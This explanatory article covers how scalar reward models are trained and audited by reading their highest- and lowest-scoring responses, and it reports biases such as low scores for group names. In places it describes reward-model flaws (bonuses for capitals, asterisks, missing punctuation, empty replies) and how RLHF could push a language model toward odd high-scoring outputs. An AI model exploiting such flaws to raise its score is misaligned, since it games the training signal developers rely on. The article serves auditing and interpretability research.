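# Highest- and lowest-scoring generated texts as a view of a reward model's objective

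## Reward models, and why their extreme outputs might be informative

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single numerical score that stands in for human preference. Developers mainly use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training procedure behind ChatGPT and many later chat systems. People compare pairs of responses, the reward model learns to predict their choices, and a language model is then trained to write responses that score well. Developers also use the scores to filter training data and to pick the best of several responses.

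Errors in the score can therefore pass into the language model. Researchers usually check a reward model by measuring its accuracy on held-out comparisons, but this gives little idea of what in a response earns a high score. A more direct method is to fix a prompt, search for the responses with the highest and lowest scores, and read them. Researchers have long done something similar with image networks, searching for the picture that most strongly activates a chosen unit. The method's weakness is that a search only for high scores may end in text that no person would write and no rater ever compared. It is then unclear whether the result is related to how the model ranks ordinary responses.

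*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) sorts current reward models into three families: scalar models, which map each response to a score; generative models, which write a judgment before stating a preference; and off-the-shelf language models that developers prompt to act as judges. According to *CDRRM* (2026), the field has shifted towards generative models, largely because a scalar score comes with no readable reasoning. That lack of reasoning is also the reason to search for the texts a scalar model scores highest and lowest. A program can rank any set of strings this way because a scalar model assigns a number to every string. Below, "reward model" means the scalar kind.

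### From comparisons to a score

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model, which reads and writes text as tokens (words and word fragments). In the standard recipe, described in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), they add a small linear layer that converts the model's internal state at the last token of the text into one number. They then train the model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a person has chosen one response over the other.

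The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every item has a hidden strength and that people's choices reflect those strengths with some noise. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, the predicted probability that a person prefers response A to response B is

P(A over B | x) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)),

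where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The training loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the person actually made:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

Suppose a reward model gives response A a score of 3.1 and response B a score of 1.1. The gap is 2, and σ(2) is about 0.88, so the model predicts that people will prefer A 88% of the time. If the rater chose A, the loss is about 0.13. If the rater chose B, the loss is about 2.13, and the next training step will narrow the gap or reverse it. If the two scores are equal, the model predicts a 50% chance for each response, and the loss is 0.69 whichever one the rater chose.

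### What a score means on its own

Only the difference between two scores enters the loss. Add 100 to both scores in the example and the gap is still 2, the prediction is still 88%, and the loss has not moved. The same holds if the added amount varies from prompt to prompt, since both responses in a pair answer one prompt. In symbols, take any amount c(x) that depends on the prompt but not on the response, and call the shifted score r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). Then

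r′(x, A) − r′(x, B) = r(x, A) + c(x) − r(x, B) − c(x) = r(x, A) − r(x, B).

In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) call two reward functions equivalent if their scores differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt, and prove that equivalent functions imply the same preferences. Preference comparisons therefore don't determine the overall level of the scores on each prompt, so a score of 4 is meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

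Score levels vary widely between reward models. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, gave ten open reward models the same prompt and the same set of one-token responses. The average score was about −30 for one model and about +17 for another.

Raw scores can still hold some usable information across prompts, even for models whose training loss does nothing to put it there. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) took 1,512 responses to 378 prompts, each with a human helpfulness rating from 0 to 4, and kept the 30% that a reward model scored highest. They then repeated the selection after subtracting from each score the average that the same model gave to other responses to that prompt. This should have done no harm if the subtracted averages carried no information, but the mean helpfulness of the selected set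 fell for all six of their main reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The safe practice when reading extremes is still to compare responses within a prompt, and to report a high score together with the scores of ordinary responses to the same prompt.

### How training uses the score

During RLHF the language model does not simply maximize the score. Training starts from a reference policy, the language model as it stood before reward training, and penalizes departures from it. The measure of departure is the KL divergence:

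KL(π ‖ π_ref) = the average, over responses y drawn from π, of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x).

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives response y to prompt x, and π_ref(y | x) is the reference policy's probability of giving the same response. With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats. It is zero when the two distributions match. If the model in training drops responses that make up half of the reference policy's probability and doubles the probability of the rest, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69 nats. The divergence grows very large when the model in training often gives responses that the reference policy would almost never give.

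The full objective is to choose π so as to maximize

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where β sets the price of departure. A large β keeps the model near its starting point and a small one leaves it freer to chase the score. The problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues derive in a few lines. Dividing the objective by −β turns it into minimizing the average of log(π / π_ref) − r/β. The term r/β can then move inside the logarithm, and the expression becomes the KL divergence between π and a new distribution, plus a term that does not depend on π. A KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when its two distributions are the same, so the best π is that new distribution:

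π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. In words, the trained model's probability for a response is proportional to the reference policy's probability times exp(r/β). A constant added to every score on a prompt multiplies the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor and cancels, so the level of the scores has no influence here either. Conventions differ between papers: *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) absorbs β into the reward and writes exp(r). From here on β is always the weight on the penalty and the exponent is always r/β. The formula describes an ideal optimum over all possible distributions, which real training runs only approximate.

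The effect of a score difference depends strongly on β. If the reference policy writes two responses equally often and their scores differ by 2, the optimal model writes the higher-scoring one 7.4 times as often as the other at β = 1, and about 55 times as often at β = 0.5. A strange string might score 10 points above an ordinary answer but be a trillion times less likely under the reference policy. At β = 1, the optimal model is still about 45 million times as likely to write the ordinary answer as the string. At β = 0.25, it is more than 200,000 times as likely to write the string. Whether a very high score on bizarre text is harmful can therefore depend on the training setup.

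### The precedent in vision

The idea of studying a network through the inputs that produce its most extreme outputs comes from work on images. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) studied what a single unit deep inside a network responds to. They held the trained network fixed and searched among images of a set overall magnitude for the one that activated the unit most. Starting from random pixels, they computed how the activation would change with each pixel, moved the image a small step in the direction of increase, rescaled it, and repeated until the activation stopped growing. They hoped that such an image would be "a good first-order representation" of what the unit does. The results were encouraging on small networks for handwritten digits and patches of natural scenes. From nine random starting points, most runs arrived at roughly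 the same pattern, and the pattern for one unit mostly did not activate the other units.

The technique is now called feature visualization. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) give the main argument for optimizing an input instead of searching a dataset for the examples with the highest activation. Many things occur together in a dataset, and an optimized image can separate what drives the unit from what merely accompanies it. But optimization without any constraint produces noise and fine repetitive patterns that activate the unit strongly and never occur in real photographs. Usable pictures require some pressure towards natural images. The strongest form of that pressure is a generative model trained on real pictures, which makes it hard to tell which parts of the result come from the network under study and which from the generator. Even a clean picture can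 mislead. One unit's optimized image looked like the top of a dog's head, but further images, optimized to differ from one another, suggested that the unit responded mostly to fur texture.

The idea carries over to reward models if the score replaces the unit's activation and the response replaces the image. Christian and colleagues make this comparison, likening high-scoring strings to the "superstimuli" of vision research, but the analogy holds only in part.

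Text is discrete, so the small steps of Erhan and colleagues have no direct counterpart. A pixel can be made slightly brighter, but the token "love" cannot be changed slightly. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) and *ContextBench* (2025), a benchmark for finding inputs that activate chosen parts of language models, both give this as the reason feature visualization was slow to reach language. Thompson and colleagues add that prompts optimized for activation alone come out as gibberish, because fluent text makes up a tiny part of all possible token strings. One advantage of discreteness is that a computer can try every possible response if the response is short enough.

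A reward score also depends on the prompt, so each question has its own highest- and lowest-scoring responses. A word that scores at the top for "What is the best thing ever?" may score badly for "What is the worst thing ever?". No single extreme output therefore characterizes a reward model in the way that one picture can sometimes characterize a vision unit, which has only one input.

The lowest-scoring texts deserve as much attention as the highest-scoring ones. Olah and colleagues mention images that drive a unit strongly negative, but researchers usually study the positive examples. A reward model learns both directions from the same training signal. For each pair, the gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss pushes the chosen response's score up and the rejected one's down with equal magnitude. The lowest-scoring responses are therefore evidence about what raters rejected, just as the highest-scoring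 ones are evidence about what they chose.

The last difference has the largest practical consequences. People don't ordinarily train another system to maximize a vision unit's activation, but they do train language models to increase a reward model's score. Training may therefore lead a language model to produce odd high-scoring responses, if β and the reference policy allow it.

### Extremes depend on the search space

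An extreme output is a response found by searching for the highest or lowest score that a reward model gives on a fixed prompt. Every such search covers some set of responses, its search space S, and the two extremes are

y_high = the response y in S with the largest r(x, y), and y_low = the response y in S with the smallest r(x, y).

S might be all single tokens, all strings of three tokens, or all responses that a certain language model is likely to write. It constrains the search, as the fixed magnitude did for Erhan and colleagues and the pressure towards natural images did for Olah and colleagues. Changing S can completely change the extremes even when the reward model stays the same.

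For example, Christian and colleagues used a small reward model, built on Google's two-billion-parameter Gemma 2, to score possible answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They scored every possible single-token answer, about 256,000 in total. There are about 17 quadrillion three-token strings, so they used a guided search for longer answers, which can miss the highest- and lowest-scoring ones.

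| Search space | Highest response | Score | Lowest response | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All single tokens | "LOVE" | 4.56 | Words for rape, and a racial slur | −9.63 |
| Strings of two or three tokens (guided search) | "LIFE" after a pair of asterisks | 9.45 | A run of programming code | −12.59 |

On their own, the single tokens suggest that the model rewards warmth and penalizes violence and abuse. The short strings suggest that formatting marks can add several points to a score and that stray code scores lower than any insult. Each description is correct for its search space, but neither shows how the model would rank two ordinary paragraphs.

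Most searches for extreme-scoring responses use one of four methods. Exhaustive scoring uses the reward model to score every token in the vocabulary as a complete response. Best-of-n and worst-of-n sampling draws n responses from a language model and keeps the highest- or lowest-scoring one. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the guided search in the table, changes a string one token at a time, using gradients to choose each swap. The fourth method gets a language model to produce extreme responses itself, either by steering it as it writes or by training it.

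### Learned objective or artifact

An extreme output can be interpreted in two ways. It may show the learned objective in concentrated form, in which case whatever gives this response a top score also raises the scores of ordinary responses the model scores in use, by smaller amounts. Or it may be an artifact, with a high or low score that depends on the text being off-distribution (unlike the responses the model was trained to compare) and does not reflect how the model ranks ordinary responses.

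The training procedure gives some reason to think that a reward model's extreme outputs reflect what raters wanted, and some reason to doubt it. Raters' choices shape the scores, so at least some of their influence probably shows at the extremes. But the loss constrains scores only on the pairs that somebody compared, which usually come from a language model's normal output, and the network extrapolates on anything else. Rafailov and colleagues justify the KL penalty partly because it keeps the language model close to the text on which the reward model is accurate. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) found leading reward models that give high scores to responses with no punctuation and to responses with random text in the middle, which raters are unlikely to have wanted. Similarly, in vision research, *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and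 colleagues, 2024) found that networks process feature visualizations very differently from natural images.

The readings can also apply to different parts of a single string. In the experiment with the Gemma model, the lowest-scoring two-token answer that the search found joined the name of a plotting package to the word "Jews". The package name looks like an artifact, since hardly any rater can have seen it offered as the greatest thing ever. The word "Jews" may reflect a more serious problem. Christian and colleagues suspect that names of minority groups appear unusually often in the unsafe or rejected responses of the training data, so the reward model learned to score them lower. If they are right, the penalty should also appear in fluent, harmless answers that mention the group, and comparing two such answers that differ only in that mention would reveal it. If the penalty appears only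 next to fragments of code, the string is very weak evidence of how the model scores normal text.

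## Scoring every possible one-token answer

Scoring every token is practical because vocabularies are small. Gemma 2 has about 256,000 tokens, and Meta's Llama 3 has about 128,000. Christian and colleagues ran this method, which they call exhaustive token search, on all ten of their reward models. They chose a question that asks for a one-word answer, sorted all the tokens by score and read both ends of the list. The highest-scoring tokens are the optimal tokens for that prompt, and the lowest-scoring are the pessimal tokens.

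### The procedure

The main prompt was "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" For each token, the search puts the question in the user's turn and the token alone in the assistant's turn, runs the reward model once, and records the score. A full search of the Gemma vocabulary takes about 256,000 runs because a reward model scores one finished response at a time, whereas a language model can give a probability for every possible next token in a single run. Four of the ten models were built on Gemma 2 and six on Llama 3 or its later versions. They had 2 to 27 billion parameters, and all were on the leaderboard of RewardBench, a standard accuracy test for reward models.

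Scoring every possible one-token answer is the only search in common use that is certain to find the true extremes of its search space, because it tries every answer in that space. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that it also removes the choices that come with sampling, such as the temperature. But the guarantee doesn't extend to longer answers. At a thousand responses a second, scoring all one-token answers in Gemma's vocabulary takes just over four minutes, but scoring all two-token answers would take about two years, and all three-token answers more than 500,000 years.

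Even for one-token answers, the exact order at the top and bottom of the list is somewhat uncertain. The three lowest tokens for the small Gemma model all score −9.625, and nearby scores differ in steps of 0.0625, which suggests that the model ran in a low-precision number format. An auditor can trust that these tokens are at the bottom, but their order means little.

Many words take two or more tokens, so a search restricted to one-token answers misses them. In their 2026 follow-up, Christian and colleagues worked with 162 nouns from a psychological dictionary and found that only 82 of them, written in lower case, were single tokens in both vocabularies. The prompt must be answerable in a single word, which rules out most of what people ask a chatbot. One-token answers also can't show how the reward model scores an explanation, a caveat or a polite refusal.

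One-token answers are also off-distribution in length for these models. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes a collection of about 82,000 comparisons whose responses average 527 tokens. Several of the ten models, including the two discussed next, learned partly from this collection. Some one-token answers are still exactly what a person would say, while others are fragments that nobody would give as an answer to any question. An exhaustive search returns both in one list, so the reader has to separate them.

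### Two models on the same question

One is the small Gemma model already introduced. The other comes from the same developer and uses the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2.

| | Gemma model | Llama model |
|---|---|---|
| Top score | "LOVE", 4.56 | "freedom", 3.36 |
| Other words near the top | felicity, sonder, wonder, hope, bliss, joy | love, life, connection, imagination, opportunity, unity |
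| Bottom score | Words for rape and a racial slur, −9.63 | ".assertFalse", −11.43 |
| Other items near the bottom | "Hitler", "murderers", "massacres", "ransomware", profanities, slurs | ".startswith", "(struct", rows of asterisks, "jihadists", words for gay people |

Both models score warm abstract nouns highest, with more words about emotion in the Gemma list and more about independence and activity in the Llama list. Grammar matters little, since the Gemma model scores "miraculous" above "miracle" even though the question asks for a thing. The surprising entry is "sonder", which few raters can have seen offered as an answer. The writer John Koenig coined it in 2012 for the realization that every passing stranger has a life as full as one's own.

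The bottoms of the Gemma and Llama lists differ much more than the tops. Christian and colleagues see a strong trace of harmlessness training in the Gemma list and of helpfulness training in the Llama list. The training data can hardly explain this difference, because the developer used the same preference data for both models. Christian and colleagues note this in the follow-up, where they trace differences of this kind to the base model.

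Part of the contrast also comes from the models' different vocabularies. ".assertFalse", a command from software testing, is a single token for Llama but not for Gemma, so it could not have appeared on the Gemma list. Christian and colleagues also published lists restricted to tokens that both vocabularies contain. Of Llama's lowest 20 tokens, 16 are pieces of code in the full list but only about eight are in the shared list, where most of the others are words for violence, disease or groups of people. Gemma's lowest 20 shared tokens still include no code. The models do differ, then, but by less than the full lists suggest.

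### The distribution and the opposite question

The scores from all ten models have a positive skew, meaning that most tokens score low and a few score far above the rest. For the Gemma model, the tokens in the shared vocabulary have a mean score of −5.28 and a standard deviation of 1.40. "LOVE" is about 7 standard deviations above the mean, while the lowest tokens are only about 3 below it. The Llama model's figures are similar, at 6.3 above and 2.9 below. The skew is 1.76 for the most skewed model but only 0.07 for one 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

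Christian and colleagues suggest that a positive skew may suit a reward model, since training pushes a language model toward high scores, where fine distinctions matter most. The skew also makes the top of the ranking more stable than the bottom. A few tokens score well above the rest, whereas many tokens have similar scores near the bottom, so a small change in the scores could change which ones rank lowest.

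Christian and colleagues then asked for the best thing ever and for the worst thing ever. The scores for "best" closely followed those for "greatest" in every model, but the scores for "worst" were not simply the reverse of those for "best". The sum of a token's two scores varied widely, whereas it would be roughly constant if a reward model judged only how pleasant a word is and reversed that judgment for the opposite question. Many tokens scored badly on both questions, some scored well on one, and a few scored well on both.

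Running a second search, for the "worst" question as well as the "best" one, gives an auditor two useful lists. Subtracting the "worst" score from the "best" score ranks tokens by how much better they fit the first question than the second. For the Gemma model, this list runs from "happy" and "joyful" down to "despair" and "warfare". Adding the two scores finds tokens that do well or badly regardless of the question. "Depends" and "impossible" do well on both, which is reasonable because they are ways of declining to choose. "Sonder" also does well on both, which suggests that its high rank doesn't come from the model having learned that sonder is a wonderful thing. If it had, the word should score poorly as an answer to the question about the worst thing.

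Whether scores change more with sentiment among positive words or among negative ones also differs between prompts. Christian and colleagues used AFINN-111, a list that rates English words from −5 (very negative) to +5 (very positive), and measured how steeply the score changes with the rating. The slope was steeper among positive words in eight of the ten models on the "greatest" prompt and in nine on the "best" prompt. On the "worst" prompt, the average slope was steeper among negative words, but only five models showed this pattern individually.

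Christian and colleagues compare this to a known effect in human choice. Offered one holiday with strong attractions and strong drawbacks and another with neither, people tend to pick the first both when asked which they prefer and when asked which to cancel. They add that developers usually ask raters which response is better and never which is worse, which may leave reward models poor at telling bad responses apart. The data here cannot establish that. The evidence from the "worst" prompt is weak, at five models out of ten, and the steeper slopes may have a simpler cause, which is that there is little reason for a model to rank wrong answers finely, and "boredom" and "cruelty" are both wrong answers to a question about the greatest thing ever.

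### Common words score higher

A reward model should score an answer by how good it is, regardless of how common the word is in English. Christian and colleagues tested this with word counts based on the British National Corpus, a large sample of written and spoken English, and found that most models gave more common words higher scores. Positive words are more common in English than negative ones, which could produce the same result when the question is about the best thing, so they repeated the analysis, controlling for each word's sentiment.

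| Prompt | Models with a significant frequency effect | The same, after adjusting for sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Best thing ever | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Greatest thing ever | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Worst thing ever | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

They call the result a "mere-exposure effect", after the human tendency to like what is familiar. The adjusted figures support a narrower claim, since the effect is clear for the "worst" prompt, mixed for "greatest" and mostly gone for "best".

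Where it exists, the effect could make trained models blander, because common words already have an advantage under the reference policy and a bonus in the score would increase it. Christian and colleagues suspect that the reward model inherits the bonus from the base language model, which learned to predict common words. Raters are another possible source. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), a study of language models used as judges, cites earlier work that attributes the narrowness of chatbots' writing partly to human preference data, because raters favor familiar text. In that case the reward model would be reproducing its raters' taste correctly. Token scores alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations, but it would help to compare how common the words are in the chosen and rejected responses in the training data.

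### Words for groups of people

The most troubling low scores go to ordinary words for groups of people. On the "greatest" prompt, the Llama model gives two words for gay people −10.9 and −11.3, close to the lowest scores in its vocabulary. The Gemma model gives a plural noun for Black people −9.25, about the same as "killers". Christian and colleagues call this "linguistic erasure". They attribute both this and the low score of "Jews" in the guided search to the unsafe and rejected examples in harmlessness data. They point to a similar failure in older hate-speech detectors, which flagged harmless sentences because they contained the word "Muslim".

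Some independent evidence supports them. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) audited Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, a widely used collection of human comparisons, and searched its prompts for 50 identity terms. "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the harmless part, for which crowdworkers had tried to provoke harmful replies, while "old", "young" and "American" appeared more often in the helpful part.

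But a word's frequency in prompts cannot directly lower its score as an answer, because both responses in a pair share the prompt. The explanation requires the group's name to appear more often in rejected responses than in chosen ones, which could easily happen. The collection that Liu and colleagues describe includes 6,709 pairs from a safety dataset, in which the chosen response to a harmful prompt is a refusal and the rejected one complies. A racist joke will mention the group, but a refusal to write one may not. Counting each name in chosen and rejected responses would test the explanation.

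When the Gemma model's scores for the "best" and "worst" questions are added together, the ten lowest totals all belong to words for ethnic, national, religious or sexual groups, with "Jews" the lowest. The ten also include "whites", and "Germans" is not far above them. The presence of minorities in unsafe examples does not obviously explain the low scores of those two words. The model may have learned something more general and more defensible. Calling any people the worst thing ever is offensive, and calling one the best thing ever is at least strange, so a careful rater might prefer almost any other answer to either question. The low scores would then be specific to these questions and would not carry over to a paragraph about Jewish history.

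Two newer studies looked at longer text, though neither settles the matter. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested 27 reward models, including two of the ten discussed here, on pairs of continuations, one fitting a stereotype and the other going against it. Leading models scored the stereotype lower for race and religion but higher for gender and profession. Both continuations follow the same context, so the test measures how a model scores claims about a group but doesn't show whether mentioning the group lowers the score. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports a test of a newer reward model in which the response stayed fixed and only the person described in the prompt changed. Identical responses scored systematically higher when the prompt described a white or male person. This is clear evidence that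 the reward model is sensitive to identity, but a shift that applies equally to every response to a prompt cancels out in training, so this result alone does not show that the language model would learn to treat anyone differently.

### Comparison with 1.8 million human choices

Christian and colleagues also compared the reward models with an outside standard, human ratings from the website EloEverything. The site shows visitors two things, people or concepts from Wikipedia, with pictures, and asks which they rank higher. It turns these choices into ratings with the Elo system from chess, which is closely related to the Bradley-Terry model. In January 2025 the data covered 7,530 items and 1,805,124 comparisons by 12,515 users.

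Each reward model scored the full list of items as answers to "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?" Many of the items are phrases, such as "Sliced bread" and "Freedom of the press", so this part of the study went beyond single tokens.

Christian and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of item pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ between a reward model and the ranking from the site's users was 0.29, ranging from 0.22 to 0.39. An average of 0.29 means that the two rankings agree on about 64.5% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The reward models agreed with one another much more, with an average τ of 0.55, or about 77.5% of pairs.

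Models agreed less with people about the items people rated lowest. Among the 100 items people rated highest, τ was 0.19, and among the 100 they rated lowest it was 0.08, not much better than chance. People ranked "The Holocaust" last, but most models ranked it considerably higher. This fits the skew in the token scores, which distinguish more clearly among good answers than among bad ones.

Some of the individual gaps are very large:

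| Item | Human rank | Average model rank |
|---|---|---|
| Universe | 1 | 320 |
| Breathing | 16.5 | 321 |
| Electronics | 78 | 3,966 |
| Human sexual activity | 45 | 5,913 |
| Black people | about 200 | 6,591 |

The models ranked feelings and ideals highest, and five of them put "Unconditional love" first. Two others had stranger favorites, "Sports bra" and the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. Visitors to the site ranked "Black people", a neutral phrase, near the top, which is the best evidence in the study that the models' low scores for group names are a fault. It counts against the idea that any careful rater would avoid naming a group, though the visitors were choosing between two items shown to them rather than offering a group as their own answer.

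The human ranking is a rough standard. The users are volunteers who do not represent any population and are not rewarded for answering carefully. They see pictures, which the models do not. They are asked which item they rank higher, so someone who puts "Universe" first may be thinking of size or importance, while the models were asked about greatness. The data are also uneven, with "Evolution" appearing in 3,195 comparisons and the rapper Mac Miller in six, so some human ranks are mostly noise, which lowers the correlation. Without knowing how well two separate groups of users agree with each other, it is hard to say how far 0.29 is below the highest correlation a model could realistically reach. The individual gaps are safer evidence than the average, at least for items with many comparisons, because noise is unlikely to move an item by 6,000 places.

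### Choices in running the search

An auditor who repeats the search has to decide how many prompts to use, because a single wording could give a peculiar result. For the follow-up, Christian and colleagues built 54 prompts from three adjectives, three endings ("ever", "of all time", "in the world") and three ways of asking for one word, each in a positive and a negative version. The differences in values they were studying appeared across the set. A full search of the Gemma vocabulary on all 54 prompts would take nearly 14 million runs per model, so they scored only words from psychological dictionaries. A sensible compromise is to search the full vocabulary on two or three prompts, including one that asks the opposite question, and use a word list for the rest.

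Vocabularies often hold the same word several times, with and without a leading space and in different capitalizations. The Gemma model's top 20 tokens, for example, contain only seven different words. Christian and colleagues averaged over such variants in part of their later work, which makes the lists easier to compare. But averaging hides differences between the variants. The Llama model gives "LOVE" 3.25 and "love" 2.28, so capitalizing the word adds almost a point. If the same holds in longer answers, a language model could raise its score by writing in capitals. It is better to keep the separate scores and average them only for the summary.

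Junk tokens, which appear at both the top and the bottom of the ranking, are harder to handle. For an eight-billion-parameter Llama model from the same developer, the second-highest-scoring answer to the "greatest" prompt is the end-of-text marker, and the sixth is ".Nullable", a programming term. An auditor can remove most of the junk by keeping only dictionary words, only tokens that two vocabularies share, or only tokens that a language model might plausibly produce as an answer. Each filter makes the list more relevant to ordinary text but can also hide a real problem. A language model in training is unlikely to produce ".Nullable", but it can easily end its reply immediately, and a reward model that scores an empty reply near the top might encourage it to do so. The audit should therefore include both the filtered and unfiltered lists.

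The last choice is how much of the ranking to report. Summaries of the whole distribution, such as the skew or the median rank of all words in a category, do not depend on a few odd tokens and allow statistical tests, but they only reveal patterns that the auditor thought to check for. No dictionary category would have turned up "sonder" or the end-of-text marker, which stand out to anyone who reads the top 20. But 20 tokens are less than 0.01% of the Gemma vocabulary, and a reader who expects a certain bias can usually find a word among them to support it.

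## Comparing extremes across models to trace where a preference comes from

The Gemma and Llama models compared above were trained by the same developer on the same preference data, yet "LOVE" scored highest in one and "freedom" in the other. The lists alone don't show whether a preference comes from the raters, the base language model or chance in training. Telling these apart requires comparing models that differ in known ways.

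### Which models agree with each other

Christian and colleagues (2025) used each of their ten models to rank the shared vocabulary as answers to the "greatest" question, then computed Kendall's τ between every pair of rankings. Every pair agreed more than expected by chance, but the level of agreement varied widely. The researchers then tried to predict the agreement from whether two models had the same base model, the same developer, a similar number of parameters, and a similar position on the RewardBench leaderboard.

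Each of the four factors predicted agreement on its own, and base model alone explained 27% of the variance. When all four were included in one regression, leaderboard position accounted for most of what the others had explained. The best combination, leaderboard position and base model, explained 80% of the variance. In that regression, sharing a base model raised τ by only 0.05, or agreement on another 2.5% of token pairs.

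That small figure is weak evidence that base models hardly matter. The three largest Gemma models held places 2, 3 and 5 on the leaderboard, and three Llama 3.1 models of equal size held places 10, 11 and 12. Models close together on the leaderboard therefore tended to share a base model and size, so the regression had little basis for separating the effects of leaderboard position, base model and size. The token ranking also has about 85,500 entries, most of which are not sensible answers, so a disagreement over a few dozen words for human values would hardly change τ.

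### Agency and communion

For the 2026 follow-up, Christian and colleagues therefore chose words that psychologists had already classified by meaning. Their main dictionary covers two broad dimensions of human motivation, agency and communion. Agency is the pursuit of individual goals, with words such as "freedom", "success" and "ability". Communion is forming and keeping relationships, with words such as "love", "family" and "friendship". The same ten reward models scored the dictionary's nouns as responses to 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

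On the positive prompts, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The differences were consistent, but the two families overlapped a great deal. Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread within a group, was between 0.40 and 0.43. If both groups follow a bell curve, a d of 0.4 means that a random member of the higher group scores higher than a random member of the lower group about 61% of the time.

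The order reversed on the negative prompts, which asked for the worst thing. Llama-based models ranked communion words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked agency words higher. This makes a difference in values more plausible, because a model that scored agency words highly for another reason, perhaps because they are common, would do so on both questions.

This check was also useful with a second dictionary, which covers five moral themes. On the positive prompts, Llama-based models favored words for authority and fairness, and Gemma-based models favored words for care, loyalty and sanctity. On the negative prompts, only the difference for care reversed. Those for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, and the one for fairness was no longer significant. An auditor who had used only positive prompts would have reported five differences in moral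 values, although the data support only one.

Christian and colleagues also counted how many of each model's ten highest-scoring tokens in the shared vocabulary belong to each category.

| Average per model | Gemma-based | Llama-based |
|---|---|---|
| Communion words in the top ten | 5 | 3.67 |
| Agency words in the top ten | 0 | 2.33 |
| Rank of those communion words | 2.88 | 3.75 |
| Rank of those agency words | none present | 6.67 |

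The Llama-based models give agency more weight than the Gemma-based models do, but they still place more communion words than agency words in the top ten, and rank the communion words higher. They do not generally prefer freedom to love.

### The same difference in the language models

If the reward models inherited this difference, it should already exist in the language models they started from. Christian and colleagues checked the pretrained versions of Gemma 2 (two billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (three billion), which have learned only to predict text, and the instruction-tuned versions, which have been trained further to answer requests. They ranked the 82 nouns that are single tokens in both vocabularies by the probability each model gave them as the next token. Both versions showed the same split between agency and communion, including the reversal on negative prompts, so the difference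 predates any reward training.

This test still relies on a word list. To find the largest differences without choosing words in advance, Christian and colleagues treated the gap between two language models as a reward model in its own right. The derivation starts from the closed-form solution given earlier, which expresses the optimal trained model π in terms of the reference policy π_ref and the reward r. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

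r(x, y) = β · log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β · log Z(x).

Anyone who knows the model before and after ideal training can therefore recover the reward that produced the change. The algebra works for any two language models that give some probability to the same responses, even if neither was trained from the other. If Gemma is π_ref and Llama is π, then r is the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cannot affect the ranking of responses, and β only changes the scale. This leaves the implicit reward between the two models, log q − log p, where p is Gemma's probability for a token and q is Llama's.

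In practice, the raw log-ratio puts junk at both ends of the ranking. Nearly every token in the vocabulary has a minute probability as an answer, and two models can easily differ by a factor of thousands on a token that neither would ever produce. Christian and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities. They call the result the mixture-weighted log-ratio (MWLR):

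MWLR = ½(p + q) · (log q − log p).

Suppose Gemma gives "Freedom" a probability of 0.04 and Llama gives it 0.40. The log-ratio is log 10, or 2.30, and the average probability is 0.22, so the MWLR is 0.22 × 2.30 = 0.51. Suppose a stray symbol has a probability of 10⁻¹² under Gemma and 10⁻⁸ under Llama. Its log-ratio is 9.21, four times that of "Freedom", so the symbol would rank far above "Freedom" in the raw list. But its average probability is about 5 × 10⁻⁹, so its MWLR is only about 0.00000005. These probabilities are invented, though the result for "Freedom" is close to its real score of 0.504.

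With the correction, an MWLR is no longer the reward in the formula, because it combines how strongly two models disagree about an answer with how often they give it. A rare answer they disagree about sharply can therefore rank below a common one they disagree about mildly. Reward model scores are not weighted by frequency, so the extremes of the two rankings are only roughly comparable.

Christian and colleagues tested the MWLR on a difference they had created. They trained a copy of Gemma to answer the positive prompts with ten words related to authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy", and compared it with the original on nine prompts held out from training. Of eight candidate measures, the MWLR was one of the two that best recovered the ten words. They preferred it to the other, which weights by only one model's probability, because swapping the two models exactly reverses the MWLR's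 ranking. The altered model answered every held-out prompt with one of the ten words, so the test was easy and does not show how well the MWLR would detect a subtle change.

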